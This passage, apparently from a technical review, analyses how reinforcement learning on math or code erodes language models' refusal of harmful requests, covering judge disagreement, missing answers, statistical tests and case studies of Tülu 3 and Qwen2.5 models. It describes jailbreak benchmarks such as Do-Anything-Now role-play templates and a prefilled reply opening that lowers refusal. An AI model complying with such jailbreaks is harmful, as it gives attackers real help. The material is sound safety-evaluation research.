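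HarmBench and StrongREJECT also differ in how they treat a model's ability, which matters during reinforcement learning because training is supposed to increase it. If a model writes a keylogger that doesn't work, the HarmBench criteria still count it as harmful compliance, while StrongREJECT gives a better keylogger a higher score. So if code training improved a model's programming but didn't change its willingness to comply, its StrongREJECT score on malware requests could rise while its HarmBench rate stayed flat. A yes/no judge that counts attempts is therefore better for tracking refusal, and a graded score is better for tracking how much useful help an attacker would get.

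Even judges of the same type give different rates of harmful compliance. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues' main judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled 14.5% of VibeThinker-3B's answers unsafe, while the benchmark's own judge labeled 38.5% unsafe. In a separate comparison, three judges labeled the same replies, and Haiku rated about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and an Opus model 11%. The three ranked checkpoints similarly, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but one judge gave a math-trained OLMo 3 variant a higher rate than its base model, while the other two gave it a lower one.

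A judge with constant error rates can still show whether harmful compliance rises or falls across checkpoints. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true rate is 5%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.05 × 95 = 9.25%. If the true rate is 15%, the measured rate is 17.75%. Both measured rates are too high, and the rise of 10 points shrinks to 8.5, but the direction is right. The comparison becomes unreliable if the judge's error rates change during training. For example, Latif and colleagues' software passed the judge only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of a long reply. As replies get longer, the judge sees a smaller share of each one and could miss more of the harmful content.

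### Three unsafe rates, and answers that never arrive

A reasoning model writes a trace, in which it works through the request, and then a final answer. It might draft the phishing email in the trace and then decline in the answer. With an open model the user can read both, so Latif and colleagues define three rates:

- **Answer only.** The judge reads the final answer. The rate is the share of recorded answers that it labels unsafe.
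- **Trace or answer.** The judge reads the two parts separately, and the output counts as unsafe if either part does. The rate is a share of all outputs, including those with no answer.
- **Whole output.** The judge reads everything in one go and gives one label. This rate is also a share of all outputs.

For the phishing example, the answer-only label is safe and the other two should be unsafe. In practice, the judge's labels can contradict each other. In a test of VibeThinker-3B with 1,600 outputs, the judge labeled 262 answers unsafe but only 247 whole outputs unsafe, even though an unsafe answer ought to make the whole output unsafe. In 41 cases it labeled the answer unsafe and the output containing it safe. A study should therefore choose one rate in advance and use it at every checkpoint, since switching between rates can create a difference of about one percentage point.

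The answer-only rate needs to be reported with answer coverage, the share of prompts with a recorded answer. On the 1,200 AILuminate prompts, VibeThinker-3B produced 765 answers, a coverage of 63.8%. The judge labeled 140 of them unsafe, which is 18.3% of the recorded answers but 11.7% of all prompts if every missing answer counts as safe.

We don't know what the 435 missing answers would have contained. If all of them had been harmful, the rate would have been 575 out of 1,200, or 47.9%, so on this evidence alone the rate could be anywhere from 11.7% to 47.9%. The traces give slightly more information, because they exist even where the answers don't. The judge found unsafe content in 20.8% of the traces, so the share of responses with unsafe content in either the trace or the answer must be at least that high.

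These answers were missing because, with greedy decoding, the model often repeated itself until it hit the length limit. The median unfinished output was about 58,000 characters long, compared with 4,300 for finished ones, and 87% of unfinished outputs repeated the same passage at least three times. When Latif and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, with a smaller limit of 8,192 tokens, the model answered 97.1% of the time on a different set of harmful prompts. Raising the limit would probably have helped less than changing the decoding.

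A checkpoint that reasons at length can run into the same problem. Zhang and colleagues' model wrote far longer math answers by the end of its training. If replies to harmful requests lengthen too, a limit that was generous at step 0 may cut off many of them by step 500. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful prompts at both checkpoints. At step 0 it finishes every reply, but by step 500 the limit cuts off half of the compliant replies and none of the refusals, which are short. That leaves 90 answers to judge, 10 of them harmful. The measured rate falls from 20% to 11.1%, or to 10% if missing answers count as safe, although the model is just as willing to comply.

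Dropping the missing answers did not fix the error here, because the limit removed harmful replies more often than harmless ones. The practical remedy is to set the limit high enough that coverage stays near 100% throughout the run, and to plot coverage under the compliance curve. If coverage falls, the test can establish only that the compliance rate lies between the value with all missing answers counted as safe and the value with all of them counted as unsafe.

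### Keeping the test the same

The prompts, chat template, decoding settings, token limit and judge all have to stay fixed across a series of checkpoints. The judge is the hardest to keep fixed because a company can update a model behind an API without notice, as Mazeika and colleagues point out. Researchers can avoid this by saving every reply and judging them all at the end of the experiment with one version of one judge. They can also check the saved replies later with a different judge. Recording how many replies the judge declines to score is also useful, because one of Latif and colleagues' judges sometimes refused to assess material on chemical or biological weapons. Mu used an uncensored model to reduce this problem.

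Repeating a test with identical settings may not reproduce its result. Latif and colleagues twice tested the same checkpoints on 200 prompts with greedy decoding. The unsafe rate of the GRPO-trained version of VibeThinker-3B was 3.0 points higher than the starting model's in one test and 5.5 points lower in the other. At most one reply in 100 matched exactly between the tests, although greedy decoding should give the same text every time. This is probably because computers add numbers in a slightly different order when they process prompts in different batches, and the tiny resulting difference can change one token and then everything after it.

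They dealt with this by generating eight replies per prompt with sampling, which put the difference at −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +1.6. Extra replies remove only part of the noise, though. If pᵢ is the chance of a harmful reply to prompt i, the variance of the average over K replies is

variance of pᵢ across prompts + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K

Suppose a model never complies with 80% of the prompts and complies half the time with the other 20%, so the overall rate is 10%. If the model writes K replies to each prompt, the variance per prompt is 0.04 from differences between prompts plus 0.05/K from sampling the replies. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the overall rate is 1.34 percentage points with one reply per prompt and 0.96 with eight. More replies can't reduce it below 0.89 points unless the researchers also add prompts.

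Even when the test stays the same, training can change how often models write in their reasoning that they may be being tested. Researchers don't control this influence on the curve.

### Intervals, paired tests and training seeds

If 50 of 500 prompts produce harmful help, the measured rate is 10%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For a measured rate p, n prompts and z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), it is

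[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

which here runs from 7.7% to 12.9%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), gives nearly the same answer at 10% but fails near zero, where many well-trained chat models sit. With 0 harmful replies out of 500 it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.8%.

Suppose a later checkpoint produces harmful help on 70 of the 500 prompts, or 14%. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.1 × 0.9/500 + 0.14 × 0.86/500), or 2.05 points. The difference of 4 points is then 1.95 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Smaller differences need many more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%, the number needed at each checkpoint is

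(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The four benchmarks contain only 2,353 text prompts in total. Some prompts overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of distinct prompts would. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, another popular set, ask for bomb-making instructions.

Fortunately, the results are not independent, because both checkpoints answer the same prompts. Some prompts are easy to refuse at every stage and others are hard, so most labels don't change. The numbers might look like this:

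| | Harmful help at the later checkpoint | No harmful help at the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help at the start | 40 | 10 |
| No harmful help at the start | 30 | 420 |

McNemar's test uses only the 40 prompts whose label changed. If training had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 30 in 40 coin tosses is about 0.002, so the 4-point rise, which was borderline in the unpaired test, is fairly strong evidence of an effect here. The paired test's advantage depends on how stable the labels are between checkpoints. If the two checkpoints' results were unrelated, about 106 labels would change and the paired test would be no better than the unpaired one.

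If 8% of labels change, as in the table, a paired test needs roughly 1,570 prompts to detect a rise from 10% to 12%, well under half the number an unpaired test needs. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off and on. The two Wilson intervals overlapped, but a paired test on 1,604 prompts found a difference of 3.2 points (p < 0.001). Two checkpoints can therefore differ even when their intervals overlap. When each prompt has several replies, the equivalent method is a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples the prompts, keeping all replies to a prompt, from every checkpoint, together.

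Testing every checkpoint against the start model makes false alarms more likely. With 20 checkpoints, the strict Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each comparison from 0.05 to 0.0025. It is usually better to choose one or two comparisons before the run, such as step 0 against step 100 and step 100 against the final step, and treat the rest as descriptive.

All of these methods measure uncertainty about particular saved models, not variation between training runs. The random seed sets the order of the problems and the answers that the model samples, so training again with a different seed can produce a different compliance curve. To show that PPO reduces refusal more than GRPO in general, researchers need several runs of each. Latif and colleagues trained one run per method, and they say that their intervals leave out this variation. Lu and colleagues used three seeds.

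If the final harmful compliance rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the average of three runs is about ±5 points. It is that wide partly because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. With five runs, the interval is ±2.5 points. More test prompts would reduce the measurement error within each run but not the difference between runs, so past a certain point a developer learns more from another run than from another thousand prompts.

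### Choosing the horizontal axis

Checkpoints are labeled by training step, which works well for comparing them within a single run. Across runs, batch sizes differ, so the number of sampled answers is a better measure of training progress, and it roughly tracks the cost of the run. It doesn't correct for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, so the weights can move very different distances in two runs with the same number of sampled answers.

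KL distance from the start model measures movement more directly, which makes it useful for comparing algorithms. If GRPO and REINFORCE++ have different compliance curves by step but the same curve by KL distance, one probably just moves faster. The distance has to be measured on harmful prompts with the test's template, not on the math prompts where training software usually logs it. Latif and colleagues note that the average of any label between 0 and 1 can't change by more than √(KL/2), where KL is averaged over those prompts. A KL of 0.02 per reply therefore limits the change in the harmful-compliance rate to 10 percentage points. But KL adds up over tokens, so at 0.001 per token a 500-token reply reaches 0.5, and the limit rises to 50 points, which is too loose to be much use.

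The fourth option for the horizontal axis is the reward gained, for instance accuracy on held-out math problems. This shows developers how much refusal falls for each point of accuracy gained. It works badly late in a run, because once accuracy stops rising, all the later checkpoints have about the same horizontal position and any further drift in refusal appears only as vertical spread. A sensible default would be to plot against sampled answers, and to add a second plot against KL distance whenever algorithms or learning rates differ.

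### Fitting a curve and testing for a plateau

With enough checkpoints, one can summarize a run by fitting a formula. A simple candidate for a rate that rises quickly and then levels off is

c(t) = c₀ + A (1 − exp(−t/τ))

where c₀ is the start model's rate, A is the total eventual rise and τ is the number of steps in which about 63% of the rise happens. With c₀ = 5%, A = 10 points and τ = 200 steps, the rate is 8.9% at step 100, 11.3% at step 200, 13.6% at step 400 and 14.8% at step 800. Checkpoints saved only every 500 steps would go straight from 5% to 14.2%, and nobody could tell how fast the rise was.

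This formula is only an illustration, and refusal need not follow it. It can't describe a rate that rises and then falls, as might happen if a KL penalty pulled the model back, or one that keeps climbing slowly. It also levels off by construction, so a good fit is not evidence of a plateau. Early data are especially misleading. A curve with A = 20 points and τ = 457 steps stays within about 0.15 points of the one above for the first 100 steps, a difference too small to detect, but by step 800 it reaches 21.5% instead of 14.8%. A short run can therefore provide an estimate of the initial speed of erosion, but very little information about where the rate will end up. A reasonable safeguard is to fit a straight line as well and check which fit better predicts held-out checkpoints.

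To show that a plateau exists, a researcher needs a different kind of test. A common mistake is to compare two late checkpoints, find no significant difference and declare the curve flat. With few enough prompts, almost any two checkpoints pass. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first states a margin, say 2 points, and then claims a plateau only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2. (The level is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin.)

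With 500 prompts and 8% of labels changing between the checkpoints, the standard error of the paired difference is about 1.26 points, so the 90% interval is ±2.1 points around the measured difference. A study of this size can't establish a plateau to within 2 points, because the interval extends past that margin even if the measured difference is exactly zero. If the true change is zero, about 1,700 prompts give an 80% chance of passing the test.

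With 4,000 prompts, the interval narrows to ±0.74 points. If the measured change between steps 400 and 800 is 1.2 points, as in the example curve, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.9. It excludes zero, so the rate is still rising, but it stays within the margin, so the stretch still counts as a plateau under the stated definition. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many more steps the developer plans to run, since a second rise of the same size would exceed the margin. The margin should also be no smaller than the test can support. Latif and colleagues measured 3.0% and 3.9% for the same OLMo 3 weights in two runs of the same greedy test, so a margin of half a point would make little sense with one reply per prompt.

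The test should compare every later checkpoint in the stretch of training with the first one, because the harmful compliance rate could rise by 5 percentage points and return to its starting level before the last checkpoint.

### A matched design

To separate the effects of model size, algorithm and training length, an experiment needs a reference run and several others that each change one of these factors. The reference could be a 7B chat model trained with GRPO on math problems for 1,600 steps.

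| Question | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does size matter? | 1B and 32B models as well as 7B | Model family, earlier safety training, GRPO, math problems, answers per step |
| Does the algorithm matter? | PPO and REINFORCE++ as well as GRPO | 7B start model, math problems, answers per step |
| Does the task matter? | Code as well as math | 7B start model, GRPO, answers per step |
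| Does length matter? | Checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 | Everything else in each run |

The three model sizes have to come from one family. Mazeika and colleagues found that susceptibility to attacks varied greatly between families but hardly at all with size within a family, so differences between one developer's 7B model and another's 32B model would mostly reflect their training recipes.

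If the learning rate stays constant, checkpoints from a single run can show the effect of training length, without separate runs for each length. But many recipes lower the learning rate toward the planned end of training. Under such a schedule, the model at step 800 of a 1,600-step run differs from the model at the end of an 800-step run, and harmful compliance could plateau because the updates had become tiny.

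Matching the algorithms is harder because the same β gives a stronger penalty in some than in others. One option is to compare them without a KL penalty. Another is to tune β until the runs reach a similar KL distance, then compare refusal at equal accuracy. The second is closer to what a developer would do, but it needs extra tuning runs.

The table implies six configurations. Five seeds each would give 30 runs and 213 checkpoints, counting each of the three starting models once. SORRY-Bench and the AILuminate demonstration set provide 1,640 prompts in total, so four replies per prompt from each checkpoint would give about 1.4 million replies to judge. Training, particularly the 32B runs, would still account for most of the cost.

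This design changes one factor at a time, so it couldn't show whether model size matters more under PPO than under GRPO. Crossing all three sizes with all three algorithms would take nine configurations for math alone, or 45 runs. A smaller first step would cross only the 1B and 7B models with GRPO and REINFORCE++. This would take four configurations, or 20 runs, and avoid training PPO's extra network.

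## Tülu 3 with PPO and Tülu 3.1 with GRPO

Tülu 3, a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, provides an early open record of how RLVR affects refusal. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*. They published weights and a safety score after each of three training stages (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR) for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In February 2025 Ai2 released Tülu 3.1 8B, which repeats the RLVR stage with GRPO instead of PPO. This allows a rare, though imperfect, comparison of the two algorithms from the same starting model.

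### The reinforcement learning stage

Each run started from the model produced by preference training (DPO). The training set for the 8B and 70B models had the 7,473 GSM8K problems, 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 14,973 instruction-following prompts, which are ordinary requests with an added constraint that a program can check, such as including a given keyword. It had no programming problems. Under PPO, a correct answer scored 10, a wrong one scored 0, and a reply that hadn't ended by the length limit scored −10.

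For the 405B model, Lambert and colleagues used only the MATH problems, because the model already solved almost all of GSM8K and the instruction-following data had helped little in early trials. The 405B run is therefore the only one of the four that used only math data.

| Run | Training prompts | Answers per step | Steps before the released checkpoint | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) | KL weight β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
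| 8B, PPO | Math and instructions | 224 | At most about 400 | 3, falling | 0.05 |
| 70B, PPO | Math and instructions | 640 | At most about 600 | 1, falling | 0.07 or 0.7 |
| 405B, PPO | MATH only | 1,856 | 75 | 1, falling | 0.05 |
| 8B, GRPO | Math and instructions | 768 | 1,920 | 5, constant | 0.01 |

The first two step counts are upper limits. The 8B run drew 100,000 answers over 446 steps. Lambert and colleagues tested the model every 100 steps and released a checkpoint from before the end. They chose it for its scores on MATH and on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, not for its safety. The 405B run stopped at 75 steps, while its MATH score was still rising, because they ran out of computing time. The 70B KL weight has two values because the paper gives 0.7 in the text and 0.07 in a table caption.

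They chose these weights after trying others. In development runs, they trained on each kind of prompt separately with β from 0.1 down to 0.01, and as low as 0.001 in some GSM8K experiments. For the final 8B runs, they tried values up to 0.15. Smaller penalties let the model move further from its starting point, and as it moved, the average score over all their benchmarks usually fell, with one exception. They did not report how refusal changed across these runs, although the math-only runs would have been close to ideal for measuring it.

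Tülu 3 also tried starting RLVR from the supervised model. That model reached the same reward on GSM8K training problems but had to move further from its starting point, and stronger starting models usually gave better test scores. The choice of starting model matters for refusal because the supervised models had the best safety scores.

### What the safety average contains

The score is the average of six benchmarks, weighted equally regardless of size. The model answers with greedy decoding, and the WildGuard classifier labels each reply as a refusal or not.

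| Benchmark | Prompts | 8B after SFT | 8B after DPO | 8B after PPO | 70B after DPO | 70B after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 plain harmful requests | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe, 250 safe but unsafe-looking | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 plain and adversarial items | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400, from 13 attack methods | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
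| Do-Anything-Now | 300 jailbreaks | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful, 210 benign, all adversarial | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 86.3 | 86.2 |

The average measures both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. On XSTest and the benign part of WildJailbreakTest, the model scores points by helping with requests that only look dangerous. A model that becomes less cautious everywhere therefore loses points on harmful prompts but regains some on harmless ones. During RLVR, the 8B model's XSTest score rose by 0.9 points while its average fell by 1.7 points, or by 2.3 points with XSTest excluded.

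The mixture makes the 70B model's result harder to interpret. More than half of the model's small net decline came from a 2.5-point drop on XSTest. The overall XSTest score doesn't show whether the model answered more unsafe questions or refused more safe ones. Its refusal of plain HarmBench requests didn't change.

In the 8B model, refusal of plain requests also barely changed, rising by 0.3 points on HarmBench and falling by 0.4 on WildGuardTest. Most of the decline came from Do-Anything-Now, which puts HarmBench requests inside jailbreak templates, typically ones that tell the model to play a character without rules. Refusals there fell from 209 of 300 prompts to 186. Someone who tested these two checkpoints only on plain harmful requests would have concluded that RLVR did not affect refusal.

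The instruction-following half of the training set may explain the decline in the 8B model. A jailbreak template is a long set of instructions, and a model rewarded for satisfying every constraint in a prompt might follow those too. The reweighting argument also applies, because refusing an instruction-following prompt would usually earn no reward. Nobody appears to have tested this on Tülu, but it would be fairly easy, since Ai2 released the GSM8K, MATH and instruction-following prompts as separate datasets. Until someone does, the decline can't be attributed to math rewards.

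### How much of the change belongs to each stage

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Change in DPO | Change in RLVR | RLVR's share of the total decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPO | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −5.9 | −1.7 | 22% |
| 70B, PPO | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | −5.4 | −0.7 | 11% |
| 405B, PPO | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | −2.2 | +1.2 | None |
| 8B, GRPO | 93.1 | 87.2 | 81.2 | −5.9 | −6.0 | 50% |

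In the three PPO runs, preference training with DPO caused most of the decline in refusal. At 405B, RLVR recovered about half of what DPO had lost. In Lu and colleagues' much smaller models, DPO also reduced refusal by more than RLVR did. If the supervised 8B model had been the baseline, the decline attributed to reinforcement learning would have been 7.6 points instead of 1.7.

Some of the RLVR changes are also too small to be sure of. Given the number of prompts in each benchmark, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points if the two sets of replies are independent. The 8B PPO decline is therefore borderline, and the changes at 70B and 405B could both be chance. A paired test would be more sensitive, but it requires the individual labels. The DPO declines at 8B and 70B and the GRPO decline are much larger than the standard error.

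In the PPO runs, larger models lost less refusal (−1.7, −0.7, +1.2), but I wouldn't put much weight on this apparent trend.

Ai2 used a third of the 8B model's learning rate to train the larger models more gently, so training intensity changed along with model size. The 70B model's KL divergence from its starting model stayed well below 1 throughout training, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to the low learning rate. The 405B run also used different training prompts and lasted only 75 steps.

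### GRPO in place of PPO

Tülu 3.1 8B starts from the same DPO checkpoint and uses the same mix of about 30,000 prompts, according to Ai2's model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*. Eleven of the twelve scores in the card's comparison with the PPO version went up, but the safety average fell from 85.5 to 81.2, although Ai2 describes the gains as "across the board". The overall average, which includes safety, still rose from 64.8 to 66.3.

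The RL stage lowered the safety score by 1.7 points with PPO and by 6.0 with GRPO. The 4.3-point gap is too large to be noise from the choice of test prompts, but Ai2 published only one run of each, so nobody knows how much the result would vary with the random seed.

Besides the algorithm, Ai2 also changed the number of sampled answers and the learning rate. According to the model card for the PPO version, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*, the full run sampled 100,000 answers, and the released checkpoint came before the end. The GRPO checkpoint came after 1,474,560 answers, at least 15 times as many as the released PPO checkpoint. Both models went through the prompt set about three times at most, but GRPO sampled 16 answers per prompt on each pass, while PPO sampled one. GRPO's learning rate was also higher and stayed constant, while PPO's fell during the run.

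The KL penalties in the two runs may have been closer in strength than the fivefold difference in β implies. PPO used a β of 0.05 with a reward of 10, which is equivalent to 0.005 with a reward of 1. GRPO used a β of 0.01, but its normalization at least halves the effective value, to 0.005 or less. The effective value is below 0.005 on prompts the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

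If the erosion of refusal grew in proportion to the number of sampled answers, the PPO run's rate would imply a decline of at least 28 points over the GRPO run. The actual decline was 6.0 points. The number of weight updates multiplied by the learning rate is a fairer, though still crude, measure of how far the weights could move. By that measure, the GRPO run had about seven times as much training as the PPO run, which would imply a decline of about 12 points. Either GRPO erodes refusal more slowly than PPO for the same amount of training, or erosion slows down as a run goes on, and two endpoints aren't enough to tell which.

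Comparing the safety change with the gain in math gives another picture.

| Run | MATH | GSM8K | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPO | +1.7 | +3.3 | −1.7 |
| 8B, GRPO | +5.8 | +5.7 | −6.0 |
| 70B, PPO | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 405B, PPO | +7.4 | +1.3 | +1.2 |

In both 8B runs, the model lost about one point of safety for each point it gained on MATH, which suggests that GRPO may only have produced a larger version of the same change. On GSM8K, GRPO looks worse, losing about one point of safety per point gained, compared with half a point for PPO. The 405B run doesn't fit this pattern, as it had the largest MATH gain and lost no safety. Ai2 (2025) presented that gain as a sign that RLVR works better at larger scale, but part of it was recovery, because DPO had lowered the 405B model's MATH score by 3.5 points.

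Starting from the same model and training on the same prompts, a longer and more heavily tuned RLVR run can lose several times as much safety as a shorter one while nearly every other score improves. Because the runs differed in length and tuning as well as algorithm, these numbers don't show that GRPO is worse for refusal than PPO.

### Turning the endpoints into a curve

The training command in the Tülu 3.1 card saves the weights every 40 steps, giving 48 checkpoints by step 1,920. The main branch of the model's Ai2 repository holds only one set of weights, along with plots of benchmark scores over the run, and the card gives a numerical safety average only for the final checkpoint. Anyone who repeated the run with the published command could test each saved checkpoint on the six benchmarks. The checkpoint at step 120 would be especially useful because it would have used 92,160 answers,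 which is about the most the PPO model could have used. If safety had already fallen by several points at that step, the likelier cause would be the algorithm or its settings, whereas a drop of one or two points would make the length of the run the likelier cause.

The Tülu runs were also short compared with Ai2's later reinforcement learning. The PPO stage took 65 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8B model (about 520 GPU-hours) and 46 hours on 256 GPUs for the 405B model (about 11,800 GPU-hours). Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* dates the release of OLMo 3 to 20 November 2025, and VentureBeat reported that Ai2 later extended the reinforcement learning of its 32B reasoning model by 21 days on 224 GPUs. That extension alone took about 113,000 GPU-hours, nearly ten times as many as the 405B run.

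## Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on math or code

Most of the Tülu runs mixed math with instruction-following prompts, so their safety losses can't be attributed to math rewards. Cho and colleagues, at Duke University and Amazon Web Services, tested models whose RLVR stage used only math or only code. Averaged over six such models, the harmful-compliance rate was 3.2 percentage points lower after RLVR. In two models that had supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions instead, it was 24.8 points higher. The difference between RLVR and supervised fine-tuning is probably real. The 3.2-point fall is much less informative, because it comes entirely from two runs that started from a model that already refused few harmful requests. The rate rose in the other four runs.

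### The models and the test

All the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and reinforcement learning started from four of them. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model specialized in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are chat models, so only these two had already received the kind of training that normally teaches refusal.

Cho and colleagues trained three of the six RLVR models themselves. Two came from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, in which Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten open base models on math with nearly the same settings. The sixth, CodeR1, is a 7B model trained on programming problems. The two supervised comparison models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and learned by distillation, imitating long written solutions from a stronger model.

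Cho and colleagues adapted the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe for their runs, adding early stopping. Each GRPO step samples eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, so a hundred steps sample 819,200 answers, a little over half as many as the Tülu 3.1 run. Zeng and colleagues started from base models because they got better math results that way. When they first gave a 24B model 4,000 steps of general supervised training, its average math score after reinforcement learning was 34.0, compared with 49.6 without that stage. Skipping supervised training also skips refusal training, and three of the six comparisons begin from models that never had any.

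The harmful prompts came from five sets, 1,418 prompts in all:

- BeaverTails: 1,000 prompts sampled from a broad collection of harmful requests.
- CoNa: 178 instructions to produce hate speech.
- PhysicalSafety: 100 requests that could lead to physical harm.
- Q-Harm: 100 harmful questions from an older helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.
- Controversial: 40 prompts on polarizing topics such as immigration.

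Two models evaluate each reply. The harmful-compliance rate comes from the HarmBench classifier, which gives a yes/no label. A DeBERTa model (a small language model often used for classification) scores each reply from 0 (safest) to 4 (most harmful). The two can disagree, and several of the study's conclusions depend on which one is used.

Cho and colleagues deliberately used a minimal prompt format, with no system message or Qwen chat markers, only the request followed by an assistant reply that already began "Let's think step by step." This opening could lower refusal, since the model can't begin its reply with "I'm sorry". When they left the phrase out for their 32B model, the harmfulness scores changed, so their rates describe these models under one unusual format. The format is also closer to how some of the models were trained. Cho and colleagues trained their own models with the same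 opening phrase, whereas the SimpleRL-Zoo 7B models were trained with Qwen's chat format. If math training taught a model to start solving whatever follows that phrase, this test would detect it, but a test with the normal chat format might not.

The models sampled their replies at a temperature of 0.6. At 0.8 and 1.0 the 32B model's harmfulness scores did not rise.

### What the average contains

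For the pooled result, Cho and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its start model on the same prompts and tested whether the differences were above zero. After RLVR, the harmful-compliance rate fell by 3.2 points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1), and the average DeBERTa score fell by 0.019, a tiny change on a scale of 0 to 4. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate rose by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83.

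Each model's rate can be calculated from the paper's results table by weighting each prompt set by its size. The changes below were calculated before rounding.

| Fine-tuned model | Start model | Training | Harmful compliance before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, math | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, math | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
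| Cho and colleagues' 7B, REINFORCE++ | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, math | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| CodeR1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Cho and colleagues' 7B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, math | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Cho and colleagues' 32B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, math | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
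| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The six RLVR changes average −3.3 points, which matches the published −3.2 to within rounding, and the two supervised changes average 24.8. The two runs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B average −14.6 points, and the other four average +2.4. (Some of the published rates for CodeR1 and the SimpleRL-Zoo Math model do not correspond to whole numbers of prompts, so the totals for those two are approximate.)

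The narrow interval around −3.2 accounts for uncertainty about the prompts but not for how much results vary between RLVR runs. If we treat the six runs as the sample, the 95% interval is roughly −13 to +7. Even that is too narrow, because two of the runs share one start model and two share another. A pooled test can also miss small rises in several models if a large fall in another cancels them.

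Only the three runs that began from chat models test whether safety training survives. Their average change is +2.3 points, about 2.7 standard errors above zero if the replies were independent, which is modest evidence of some erosion.

### Why a model that rarely refused looked safer

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful help on 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts, compared with 14.3% for the 7B chat model. The rate fell to 52.6% after GRPO and 38.0% after REINFORCE++. Arithmetic rewards seem unlikely to teach a model to refuse, and scores from the second judge, DeBERTa, suggest that they didn't. Over all 1,418 prompts, the average DeBERTa score was 2.78 for the starting model, 2.75 after GRPO and 2.69 after REINFORCE++. The two chat models scored between 1.0 and 1.4. If the math model had learned to refuse, its score should have moved much closer to theirs.

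A more likely explanation is that the replies stayed unsafe in tone but became less useful. The HarmBench classifier's instructions don't count vague or very short replies as harmful, and they require actual code when the request is for malware. A model that turns a request into a muddled word problem, or repeats itself until it hits the length limit, could therefore be classified as safe. Zeng and colleagues report that many of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to math problems were cut off during training because the model can only handle about 4,000 tokens. Reading a few dozen of the saved replies would probably show whether this explanation is right.

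The math scores for the REINFORCE++ run also suggest that its output degraded. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measurements should be read together with capability, and doing so here suggests a different conclusion than safety alone. The table shows accuracy before and after training on GSM8K and on MATH500, a held-out set of 500 competition problems. CodeR1 has no entry because Cho and colleagues did not report its math scores.

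| Fine-tuned model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | +2.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo Math-7B | 65.6 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | −8.8 |
| 7B, REINFORCE++ | 65.6 → 66.2 | 63.6 → 57.8 | −20.4 |
| 7B, GRPO | 91.4 → 90.4 | 77.2 → 76.2 | +2.3 |
| 32B, GRPO | 95.5 → 95.6 | 81.6 → 82.2 | +4.0 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.5 → 95.6 | 81.6 → 93.2 | +15.2 |
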